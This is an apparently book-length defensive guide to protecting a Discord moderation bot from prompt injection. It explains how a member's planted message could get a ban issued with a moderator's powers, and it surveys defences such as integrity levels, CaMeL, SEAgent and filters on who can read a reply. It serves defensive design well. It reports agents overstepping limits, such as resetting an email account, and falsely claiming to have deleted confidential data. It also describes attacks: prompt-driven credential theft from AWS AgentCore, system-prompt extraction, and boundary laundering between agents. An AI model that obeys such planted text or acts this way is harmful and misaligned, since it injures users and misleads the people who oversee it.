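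According to OpenClaw, only the owner can use the tool that creates scheduled jobs, whatever the other settings. This stops Ana from creating a job directly, but a run that the owner starts can still read her message and create the job for her. The job will keep running after someone deletes the message.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless the owner told them to, and many of the jobs failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February. But in another case, agents turned passing requests into background processes with no stopping condition. An operator should therefore review the list of jobs from time to time, including those that nobody remembers requesting.

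### Who may trigger the bot and whose text it sees

OpenClaw calls its control over who can start a run trigger authorization, and its control over what other text the model receives context visibility. A setting called contextVisibility decides what happens to quoted replies, thread history and forwarded material:

| Setting | Other people's text that reaches the model |
|---|---|
| all (the default) | Everything, as received |
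| allowlist | Only text from senders on the active allowlists |
| allowlist_quote | The same, plus one message that the requester explicitly quotes |

An operator can choose a setting for one channel, one account or the whole installation. The filter works on Discord, among other platforms. If the program doesn't recognise a combination of policies, it leaves the extra text out.

On Dev's server the filter would do little by itself, because it uses the same allowlists as the trigger. Dev wants every member to be able to ask questions, so Ana is on the list and her text passes. He could run a separate agent with only moderators on its list. That agent wouldn't see Ana's messages, so they couldn't misuse a moderator's powers, but it also couldn't summarise an argument between two members. With allowlist_quote, Carla could show it one message at a time, but that message might contain the instruction.

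The filter also covers only text that the chat platform supplies with the request. OpenClaw describes it as a filter for "supported channel-supplied context" and separately lists tool results and fetched pages as content that sender checks don't clean. Dev's history search returns tool results, so it would need its own filter.

OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat the default as a flaw. If a report shows only that the model can see text from people who aren't on the allowlist, they classify it as a suggestion for hardening. According to OpenClaw, they also close reports of prompt injection if the attack didn't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. Dev can't expect a security patch for what happened to Ben, because no OpenClaw control would have failed.

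### The low-water-mark rule

Computer scientists designing military systems in the 1970s studied a similar problem, in which trusted programs might read unreliable data. Their models give every running program and file an integrity level. A program's level reflects how far people trust it, and a file's level reflects how much damage an improper change could do.

Under the low-water-mark rule, a program's level falls to match the least trustworthy thing it has read. Let *I*(*s*) be the level of a running program *s*, and *I*(*o*) the level of a file *o*. When *s* reads *o*, its new level becomes

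*I*′(*s*) = min(*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)).

From then on, *s* may change a file or start another program only if the level of that file or program is no higher than the level of *s*.

These limits prevent unreliable data from reaching anything more important, even through a chain of programs. After a program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's, and it can write only to files at or below its own level. So if data from file A eventually reaches file B, B's level can't be above A's.

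Applied to a moderation bot, the rule gives each run the rank of its least trusted input. Let outsiders have rank 0, members 1, helpers 2, moderators 3 and administrators 4. Carla's request for a summary then goes as follows:

| Event | Rank of the text | Rank of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Carla asks for a summary | 3 | 3 |
| The search returns a message from Ben | 2 | 2 |
| The search returns Ana's message | 1 | 1 |
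| The model calls the ban tool on Ben | | 1, but a ban needs 3: refused |

Dev's standing instructions have rank 4, so they don't lower anything. The program works out the other ranks from the event data. The run can still use the answer tool, so Carla gets her summary. If she wants Ben banned, she can ask in a new run whose context contains only Dev's instructions and her request.

Under this rule, whether an action is allowed depends on what the bot has already read. If Carla asks the bot to ban Ben and then summarise the argument, both actions succeed, because the run still has rank 3 when it calls the ban tool. If the bot reads the argument first, the check blocks the ban. A run's rank never rises again after it drops, so the program has to start again with an empty context to restore it. In a channel where the conversation never ends, one message from Ana would hold every later run at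 rank 1 for as long as the message stayed in the context.

The program must rank each text by who could have changed it. Under this rule, Negev's constitution would have had an outsider's rank even though Ash helped write it, and the removals would have failed. Anything the bot writes needs a rank too. If Carla's run saves its summary to memory, the entry gets rank 1 because Ana's text may have influenced it. Otherwise, Ana could get her instruction into memory through the summary, and a later run would read it as the bot's own note.

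On some servers, roles can't be ranked from least to most powerful. An event organiser might be allowed to post announcements but not to kick people or time them out, while a helper can time people out but not post announcements. The program then allows only the actions that everyone whose text is in the context may take, so a run containing text from both people can neither post announcements nor time anyone out. This extends the earlier rule for combined requests to all the text in the model's context.

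The rule can't detect when text passes from one person to another outside the program. If Carla copies Ana's message into her own request, Discord correctly reports Carla as the author, and the run keeps rank 3. Ana can also mislead Carla instead of triggering the ban tool. If she gets the model to write a summary that makes Ben look guilty, Carla may ban him herself.

The larger problem is that under this rule, a bot that reads public chat could almost never moderate it. A harmless "good morning" from Ana lowers the run's permissions as far as an attack does. Even if moderators wrote half of a channel's messages, randomly mixed with the rest, a run that included the last ten would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing none from a lower rank. In most public channels, moderators write far less than half. And to deal with an account that is posting scam links, the bot usually has to read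 that account's messages, and it is then no longer allowed to time the account out.

The same models include two other rules, both of which Dev has already considered in some form. The first, the plain rank check, lets a program read anything and limits only what it may change directly. The program must then judge what it reads, and Dev's bot would rely on the language model to do that. The second, the allowlist filter, forbids a program to read anything below its own level, so Carla keeps her powers but doesn't get her summary. Designs that separate the part that reads from the part that acts are meant to recover some of what is lost under these rules.

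Dev can also calculate the low-water mark without enforcing it. One version in the 1970s work blocks nothing and only records how far unreliable data may have influenced each file. Dev's program could log the lowest rank in the context next to every ban, or ask Carla to confirm the ban when that rank is below hers. The log entry for Ben's ban would then show a moderator as the requester and rank 1 as the lowest input, so Dev would know to check what the bot had read.

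## Separating the part that reads messages from the part that acts

The planted instruction got Ben banned because the same model, in a single run, read Ana's message and could call the ban tool with Carla's powers. Dev can give these two jobs to different bots, different stages of a run or different models. He can also leave them together and have the program track where each piece of text goes. Coarse separations are easy to build but stop the bot from doing much of its intended work. Finer ones let it do more of that work but need more code, which can contain mistakes.

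### One bot for members and one for moderators

Dev could run two bots with separate accounts. The members' bot answers questions and searches public channels. The moderators' bot has the moderation tools and takes requests only from moderators in a private channel. It never reads the public channels, so Ana's messages don't reach it. If she gets the members' bot to attempt a ban, Discord rejects it because that account has no permission to ban anyone.

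OpenClaw's advice follows the same idea, recommending separate installations for groups that don't trust each other. Each installation supports one "trust boundary", meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and ideally runs on its own machine. According to OpenClaw, separate conversations help privacy but don't give each person separate powers. A company team can share an agent if it handles only company business, runs on its own machine and isn't logged in to anyone's personal accounts.

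The same rule explains why the maintainers close reports that show only a prompt injection. They also close reports that assume hostile users on one installation, but they accept a report if the model gets past a control that OpenClaw promises to enforce. The guard on the agent's own settings was such a control, which the OSV advisory calls "the explicit model-to-operator boundary" for saved settings. The distinction is reasonable because maintainers can repair a guard but not a model's tendency to follow text.

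People still run shared agents, as Shapira and colleagues did in *Agents of Chaos*. CVE-2026-27484, a flaw in OpenClaw's own moderation tools, mattered only where someone other than an administrator could message the agent, and the maintainers fixed it. A team of moderators could use those tools without breaking the rule if nobody else could start a run, but their agent might still read everyone else's messages.

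Two agents inside one OpenClaw installation are less separate than two bots. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read other agents' conversations and send messages into them. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the message tool can also write to other conversations and chat platforms. If Dev routed members to one agent and moderators to another, Ana could try to get the members' agent to pass her instruction to the moderators' agent. To prevent this, Dev would have to turn off messages between agents and restrict each agent to its own conversations, or use two installations.

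Running two bots creates extra work, and Carla does most of it. When there is an argument in the trading channel, she reads a summary from the members' bot and then types her decision to the moderators' bot, because neither bot can both summarise the argument and act on it. Eventually a moderator will ask Dev to give the moderators' bot a history search, and if he agrees, the bot that can ban people will be reading Ana's text again.

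### Removing tools partway through a run

A single bot can do the two jobs at different times. The program starts Carla's run with all her tools and removes the dangerous ones just before the model reads anything written by an outsider. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence and proves what it achieves.

The proof compares the bot with an imaginary reference bot, which follows the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real bot passes if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the reference bot. Dongol shows that every plan passes if the program permanently revokes, at the first untrusted read, all the tools an injection could call. The result holds however the model interprets the hostile text, provided that each injection causes a single tool call and that neither secrets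 nor the program's refusals affect when the model obeys. Dongol verified each step with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

Restricting an agent's tools after it reads an untrusted message leaves it open to attack. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an untrusted email, removes its sending tool, and then reads a secret. Before the tool is removed, the email can make the agent send something it already had in memory.

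The theorem concerns leaks, so it does not cover a wrongful ban that reveals nothing new to Ana, although the same fence clearly stops that ban as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies the method to wrongful actions, using cases such as a bill containing instructions for a banking agent to pay the attacker as well. It also describes a session fence, which returns the tools only when a new session begins.

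For Dev, a fence amounts to the low-water-mark rule with two levels, so Carla again needs a new session to ban someone after a summary. Dongol points out that a program that refuses every call also passes the test, so an operator has to check separately that the bot can still do its work. Dev also can't remove the answer tool, because the bot needs it to post the summary, so the fence doesn't prevent anything Ana can do with that tool.

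### A reader that can only fill in a form

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe designs that limit what the agent can do. Several of these designs give the untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools.

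OpenClaw advises operators to use a simple version of this separation, in which a reader agent without tools summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. The reader cannot act on what it reads, but its summary is free text and could still include Ana's instruction. If it does, the main agent receives the instruction in a note from another agent, which looks more trustworthy than a message from Ana.

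A stricter reader returns only fixed fields, and ordinary code checks them. Suppose Carla asks the bot to summarise Tuesday's argument and say who broke which rule:

1. The program fetches the messages and gives them to the reader.
2. The reader returns a summary and a list of records, each with a user ID, a rule number and a message ID.
3. The program posts the summary for Carla without showing it to the acting model.
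4. The program checks that each rule exists and that the message with that ID came from that user. It discards any record that fails.
5. The acting model, which has the moderation tools, receives the remaining records and Carla's request.

Ana's instruction to ban Ben reaches only the reader, which can't ban anyone. Even if the reader follows her instruction, it can pass on only entries in the form. With 50 people in the argument and 12 rules, a record can name any of 600 combinations of person and rule. Ana may influence which combination the record names, but she can't add a sentence to it.

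Any free-text field filled in by the part that reads messages would undo this separation. A ban tool usually accepts a reason, and Dev might let that part write it. He should have the program fill in the reason from the rule number instead.

Ana can still get the reader to report falsely that one of Ben's real messages broke rule 4. The record passes every check, and the acting model cannot detect that it is false. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a narrower design, map-reduce, that prevents this particular false report. It gives each item to a separate copy of the reader. In their example, an agent looks for invoices among a user's files, and each copy reads one file and answers yes or no. A malicious file can at worst get itself treated as an invoice.

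On Dev's server, each copy would read one message and return the number of the rule it broke, or zero if it broke none. The program would take the author's user ID from the event data. Ana's message could then affect only the record about that message, which carries her own ID. She could persuade the copy reading it to return zero, but she couldn't use it to get a violation recorded against Ben.

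Reading each message separately removes its context. "You know what happens next" may be a threat or a joke, and a model can't determine which from that message alone. A channel with 200 messages also requires 200 calls to the model. A model that reads only single messages can't summarise an argument, so Carla's summary still has to come from one that reads the whole argument.

Some requests don't need a reader. If Carla asks the bot to ban an account she picked from autocomplete, the model only has to translate her sentence into a tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a design limited to this translation an action selector. The model never sees what the tools return, so text in the results can't influence it. This design doesn't protect against the requester's own words, so the rank check still has to handle those.

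### A plan written before the reading starts

A form works for jobs that Dev has foreseen, but moderators also ask for things he hasn't, which require the bot to combine its tools in new ways. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a general design called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in named variables. The privileged model specifies where to use a variable, and ordinary code inserts the value, so the privileged model never reads it.

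CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, develops this into a complete system. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before anyone's messages have been read. For Carla's summary, the program might be:

```
messages = search_history(channel="trading", day="Tuesday")
summary  = reader("Summarise this argument.", messages)
answer(summary)
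```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs only these lines. Ana's instruction is in `messages`, and the quarantined reader may follow it, but the program contains no call to the ban tool. The most Ana can do is change `summary`. She might get a scam link into it, and the bot would post the link under its own name. Ben is protected because untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

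The property depends on keeping untrusted text away from the planner. IsolateGPT also gives each tool its own isolated model, but it let its planner read retrieved documents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile instructions placed in those documents succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases, depending on the kind of harm.

Now suppose Carla asks the bot to ban whoever posted a scam link today:

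```
messages = search_history(channel="trading", day="today")
culprit  = reader("Which account posted the scam link?", messages)
ban(culprit)
```

This plan does contain a ban, and the target depends on text that Ana can write. CaMeL's second protection deals with such values. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags of the arguments. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suits Dev, in which a call to `remove_user` may proceed only if the value that identifies the user is trusted.

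Under this policy the interpreter blocks the ban because `culprit` came from untrusted messages. Choosing one narrow field doesn't make the value trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, shows that an email address the reader extracts from an email also stays untrusted. For the ban to go through, Carla would have to name the account herself, so that the ID comes from her own message.

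### What a fixed plan costs

A planner that can't see the data has to guess what it will find. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from tasks where the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent adds the step at that point, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program.

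The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions, and Dev could do the same for seven tools in an afternoon.

Those tests used CaMeL without any policies on data. Nikolaou and colleagues turned the policies on and ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, without attacks. It completed 49, including 6 of the 21 tasks set in the chat application Slack, which are the closest to Dev's server. A stronger model would do better on some tasks, because the small one often wrote a plan that didn't accomplish the task. But a better plan won't help where the task requires the bot to act on something it read in a message, because the policies forbid that.

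CaMeL checks each call separately, just before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before it runs and can enforce an order of steps, such as requiring approval before a drastic action. In a test on security operations, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds but is only weak evidence of CaMeL's general quality. Dev could use such a rule to reject any plan that bans someone without writing to the moderation log.

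### Text that passes from one agent to another

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own planner and reader. One agent queried a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, having planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

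The first two agents handled the planted text correctly as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats everything in a request as coming from its user. The planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and also emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

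OpenClaw's advice to pass a reader agent's summary to the main agent has the same weakness. A members' bot that forwards reports to a moderators' bot would have it too.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can use but not read. The interpreter refuses to let any tool's output into the instruction. To test this, the team split AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and made 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence:

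| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the separate agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

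GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a good model makes them unnecessary, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt and human attackers in large contests have beaten every leading model. The case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on the results in the table. If the interpreter works correctly, even an attack that nobody has thought of yet can't add a ban to Carla's summary.

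### Choosing between paths in the plan

Ana may not need to add a step if the plan already contains the one she wants. Suppose Carla asks the bot to read the trading channel and ban Ben if he threatened anyone:

```
messages = search_history(channel="trading", day="Tuesday")
if reader("Did Ben threaten anyone?", messages) == "yes":
    ban(ben)
```

The ID in `ben` comes from Carla, so a policy that checks only the target's tag allows the ban. But Ana's text affects whether the interpreter reaches that line. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It studies agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, where an attacker uses false buttons to send the agent down a dangerous path that its plan allows. The paper tests redundant checks as a defence. On Dev's server, a second reader would receive the same false message as the first and might well make the same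 mistake.

Control-flow integrity does not prevent branch steering, because both outcomes are already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that computer-use agents also need data-flow integrity, meaning limits on what data can influence. Its defence, COBRA, fixes in advance what each branch of the plan may do. Dev could adopt a simple form of this by not letting the bot ban anyone in a branch whose condition depends on a member's text.

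That rule works only if the interpreter detects the dependence every time. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies cases that CaMeL's interpreter misses. A variable can keep its trusted tag even though its value reveals the result of an untrusted condition, especially when the program skips the branch that would have changed the variable. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. Developers can correct these faults in the code, but until they do, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

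### Labels and rules for every tool

In mandatory access control, the operator labels the parts of a system, and a central program enforces rules based on those labels. No other part of the system can switch the rules off. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which applies this method to AI agents. The agent works as usual and needs no plan in advance, while SEAgent keeps a graph of each movement of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for a forbidden path leading to that tool.

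Each tool has five labels. One says whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical, and another whether it reads, writes or executes. The rest give the sensitivity of the operation, whether its result is trusted or unfiltered, and whether the result contains personal data. Dev might use these labels, among others:

| Tool | Action | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search history | Read | Low | Unfiltered |
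| Read the moderation log | Read | High | Unfiltered, because moderators quote members in it |
| Answer | Write | Low | Trusted |
| Time out | Write | Moderate | Trusted |
| Kick, ban, announce | Write | High | Trusted |

The main rule against planted instructions forbids any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external text to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes or executes. In Carla's run, the history search adds a link from the search tool to the agent. When the model calls the ban tool, SEAgent finds the path from the search through the agent to the ban and blocks the call. SEAgent allows the summary because the answer tool has low sensitivity.

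A wrong label removes the protection without any warning. If Dev labelled the history search as local, because the messages are on his own server, the rule wouldn't match. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so Ben would be banned.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In the Slack tasks, the success rate fell from 84.1% to zero. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, an older benchmark. These results follow almost directly from the rule, since an attack of this kind has to use the path that the rule forbids.

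Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much legitimate work the rule prevents. When they rewrote the benchmark's conversations as single requests, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool and with three or more, but worse on tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved looking something up on Wikipedia before making a sensitive change. When they used the original conversations and SEAgent's memory system, success on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, though it rose in the other groups.

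SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks because few of the tested tasks go from reading outside text to taking a sensitive action. Moderation does this constantly, so SEAgent's rule would obstruct it much as the low-water-mark rule does.

SEAgent can prompt the user for a decision instead of blocking an action. One option is to allow the same pattern permanently, and that exception then overrides the rule. If Carla grew tired of the prompts and chose this for a path from the history search to the ban tool, she would turn off the protection against the attack that got Ben banned. Dev should remove the permanent option.

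Under the low-water-mark rule, a single message from Ana in a busy channel could restrict every later run. SEAgent avoids this by clearing the agent's context and the graph after each request. For the next request, a model selects the relevant earlier entries, and SEAgent restores them to the context along with their links in the graph. Ana's message then restricts a later run only if that run uses it.

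### A false fact in a valid field

Ji and colleagues also attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL's planner correctly planned to read the message and grant access to the ID in it. But the attacker had added text to the message, telling the reader to forget what came before and giving the attacker's own ID. The reader returned that ID, and the agent gave the attacker access.

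No step was missing or out of place. In a general analysis of the dual LLM pattern, Dongol also finds that an injection can no longer call a tool, but the attacker can choose the reader's answer.

A policy that accepts only trusted IDs would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the owner's honest request, because the daughter's ID came from the same message. SEAgent's rule has the same effect if the operator labels the message tool as external and unfiltered. Neither rule distinguishes the true ID from the false one, because both IDs arrive by the same route.

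On Dev's server, Ana could get Ben banned without giving the bot an instruction. If Carla asks the bot to ban the scammer whose ID is in the reports channel, Ana can post there that Ben is the scammer and give his ID. Training a model to ignore commands in the text it reads does little against this, because her message contains no command. The rank check limits the damage to people ranked below Carla, which includes Ben.

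The program can avoid some of these lies by getting facts directly instead of from the reader. If Carla replies to the scam message and tells the bot to ban its author, the program can take the author's ID from the event data. Ordinary code can also check when and in which channel an account posted, and whether the message contained a link to a known scam site.

Deciding whether a message was a threat takes judgement, so event data can't settle it. Ana's text can sway the decision if the part that reads messages makes it. If Carla decides instead, the bot should show her the original messages with their authors, because its summary may already contain Ana's version of the argument.

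## Keeping secrets from members who ask for them

Carla may also want to see Ben's record to decide whether he made a threat, so she asks the bot for his earlier warnings. If she asks in the trading channel, everyone there can read what the moderators wrote about him and perhaps who complained. This can happen without the bot banning anyone or using a tool that Carla lacked the rank for.

### When the answer does the harm

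The program can block a ban by refusing to pass the model's tool call to Discord. Leaks are harder to block because the bot can disclose a secret in an ordinary reply, and the rank check allows replies regardless of their content. To stop a leak, the program would have to work out what readers could learn from the reply. For example, if the bot describes the reporter as the only person who sold Ana a sword on Tuesday, Ana knows who it is even though the reply contains no name. Carla can't undo a leak the way she can lift a wrongful ban.

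The third case in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) shows that a model's refusal does little to protect a secret the model can see. An agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked. This is probably because the first request named the number and the second mentioned only the email.

The same thing can happen on Dev's server without anyone misusing the log tool. Suppose the bot answered Carla's question an hour ago and the log entries are still in the channel's context. If Ana asks for a recap of the conversation, the model can include those entries without calling the log again. The program then has no log call to refuse and could only block the answer itself.

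A refusal can itself disclose something. If Dev's bot tells Ana that it can't reveal who reported her, she learns that somebody did. In the study's first case, the researcher Natalie gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then pressed Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset its email account and lost access to its mail. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

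### What the model needs to see

The safest way to stop the bot from revealing a secret is to leave the secret out of the model's context. Dev can review each item the bot could reveal and decide whether the model needs it.

| Secret | Does the model need to see it? |
|---|---|
| The bot's token, passwords | Never; the program uses them |
| The bot's instructions | Always, so they should contain nothing secret |
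| The moderation log | Only when a moderator asks and only moderators will see the reply |
| Reporters' names | Rarely; the program can replace them with numbers |
| Private channels | Only when everyone who will see the reply can read them |
| A member's private messages to the bot | Only in that member's own conversation |

Reporters' names need extra care because moderators can often discuss a report without knowing who made it. The program can replace a reporter's name with "reporter 1" in the text it gives the model, then restore the name in a reply that only moderators will see. The report's wording may still reveal who wrote it.

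A filter on outgoing text also helps protect secrets with a fixed form, such as the bot's token. It won't recognise the person who sold the sword, and a model can translate or paraphrase most other secrets.

### Tools that can reach credentials

Dev's program keeps the bot's token out of the context, but the model could still get the token if he gives it a tool that can read where the program stores it. OpenClaw can take its Discord token from its settings, from an environment variable (a value the operating system passes to the program) or from a separate store. OpenClaw's guidance warns that if a shared agent has credentials or sensitive files, "any allowed sender can potentially drive exfiltration via tool usage". Its recommended starting configuration turns off the tools for files and commands.

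A tool for opening web pages looks safer than one for reading files, but in some installations it can also reach credentials. On 8 October 2026, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), the research team of the security company Zenity disclosed a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running AI agents. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes the attack, which began with a single prompt:

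1. The prompt made the agent's server send a web request to an internal AWS address that supplies temporary credentials to programs running there.
2. AgentCore still used the first version of this credential service, which answers a simple request. The attacker got the agent's credentials.
3. The default role attached to those credentials also gave access to other agents in the same AWS account and region. The attacker could inspect their source code and read their users' conversations.

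The model may have had no secret in its context when the attack began. It then fetched one, and the only obstacle in the model itself would have been an instruction never to reveal credentials. Zenity adds that the flaws allowed lasting manipulation of the agents' behaviour. Zenity's headline limits the damage to agents "within an AWS Account and Region", but Spcnet.it's headline mentions only the region, so it sounds as if one customer's agent could take over another's.

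Zenity reported the flaws in December 2025. By February 2026, AWS had moved AgentCore to the second version of the credential service, which blocks most simple page-fetching tools by requiring a program to get a session token first. But SC Media reports that the excessive permissions remained until at least September. During those months, anyone who found another way to get an agent's credentials would have had the same access to the other agents.

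Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also examined the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically and called it a significant risk. Agents store past conversations in memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can take what other users told the agents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws that the security company BeyondTrust found in AgentCore's tool for running code. The function that installs software packages accepted package names written to run as commands inside the sandbox, and those commands could read the sandbox's temporary credentials. AWS replaced its list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust got past that rule too, and AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1.

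The attack required a vulnerable version, a package name that an attacker could influence and a sandbox with a role attached. BeyondTrust therefore recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS, which removes the credentials the attack is meant to steal. For the same reason, Dev should run any web or code tool on a separate machine that doesn't hold the bot's token. None of his seven tools needs web access or code execution.

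### The bot's instructions

Dev's instructions are in the context of every run, including the ones Ana starts. She can ask the bot for them, ask it to translate them, or work out a rule by watching what it refuses. In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its confidential instructions, which included the internal name Sydney. Newer models are less likely to reveal their instructions when asked, but Dev should still write his as if every member could read them.

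He should keep passwords, unreleased announcements and the names of members the moderators are watching out of the model's prompt. If the bot ignores a member's first two offences, that limit should also be in the program instead, because Ana could plan two unpunished offences if she learned it. Even a phrase that earns a member a role, as in Grudzień's example, stays secret longer if ordinary code compares it with the message and it is never included in the prompt.

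Ana gains very little from learning the names of the tools or the rule that only moderators may ban, because the permission check applies either way. The danger is greater when the instructions are meant to be the check. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", so even if a prompt tells an agent to show each user only what that user may see, a user can talk it into showing more.

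### Searching with the requester's rights

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend limiting each query to the user's permissions and filtering the results before they reach the model's context. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to open it either.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes one way to build this. Sales and finance employees share an agent that looks up customer information. When an employee logs in, the identity system puts their department into a signed token that is sent with their request. The database then returns only that department's records, and the sales service Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to the individual user. AWS calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". If a salesperson persuades it to look for invoices, the database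 rejects the request.

The AWS design is weaker for collections of documents, because the application adds the filter that selects the right department, and a mistake in that filter could expose other departments' documents. Where a company needs stricter separation, AWS recommends a separate collection for each group.

Dev needs his own filter because Discord checks only the bot's permissions when the program searches the history. For Ana's requests, the program should search only the channels that she can view and whose history she can read. It should check access to private threads separately, since someone who can open the main channel may not have access to a private thread in it.

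Some programs copy messages into an index to make searches faster. The index must store each message's channel ID, and the program must check Ana's current access at each search. Otherwise, if Dev makes a channel private on Friday, Ana can still find everything the program indexed there on Thursday.

### Carla asks in a public channel

Filtering by the requester's rights doesn't protect the log when Carla asks about it in the trading channel. She is allowed to read the log, but Ana and everyone else there are not. The program also has to check who will see the reply.

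Let *R*(*c*) be the set of people who can read channel *c*. A reply in channel *d* may use material from channel *s* only if

*R*(*d*) ⊆ *R*(*s*),

which means that everyone who can read the reply can also read its source. Suppose Carla asks who reported Ben on Tuesday:

| Where she asks | Who can read the reply | Can the bot use the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading channel | Every member | No |
| Private moderators' channel | Moderators and administrators | Yes |
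| Private message to the bot | Carla | Yes |

In the trading channel, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The program stores Carla's user ID and records the trading channel as the destination.
2. The model calls the tool that reads the log.
3. The rank check passes, because Carla is a moderator.
4. The program compares the readers of the two channels and refuses the call. No log entry enters the context.
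5. The bot replies that it discusses reports only in the moderators' channel.

The program gives the same reply whether or not a report exists, so Ana learns nothing from it. Carla repeats her question in the moderators' channel, where the program allows the call.

If changing channels becomes a nuisance, the bot can post a button under its reply. Discord lets the program answer a button press with a message that only the person who pressed it can see. Ana can press the button too, so the program must check the user ID from the button press. It must also keep the private answer out of the trading channel's stored conversation, or Ana could ask the bot for it later.

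The announce tool needs the same comparison, with the announcements channel as the destination. Carla may ask in the moderators' channel for an announcement about a banned scammer just after the bot has read the log there. Everyone can read the announcements channel, so the program should refuse to post text from that run. Carla can start a new run and give it only the facts she wants to publish. The program therefore has to record what each run has read, much as CaMeL does with labels on data.

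On a small server, Dev can put each channel in one of two groups, public or moderators only, and let material from the second group appear only in moderators-only channels. He then doesn't need to work out who can read each pair of channels. This rule treats some harmless combinations as leaks, but it is easy to check.

### Separate memory for each conversation

The rule also covers private messages. Only Ben can read his conversation with the bot, so the program can use that conversation only in private replies to him. If Ben tells the bot privately that he is thinking of leaving the moderation team, Ana shouldn't be able to find out by asking the bot what people have been saying.

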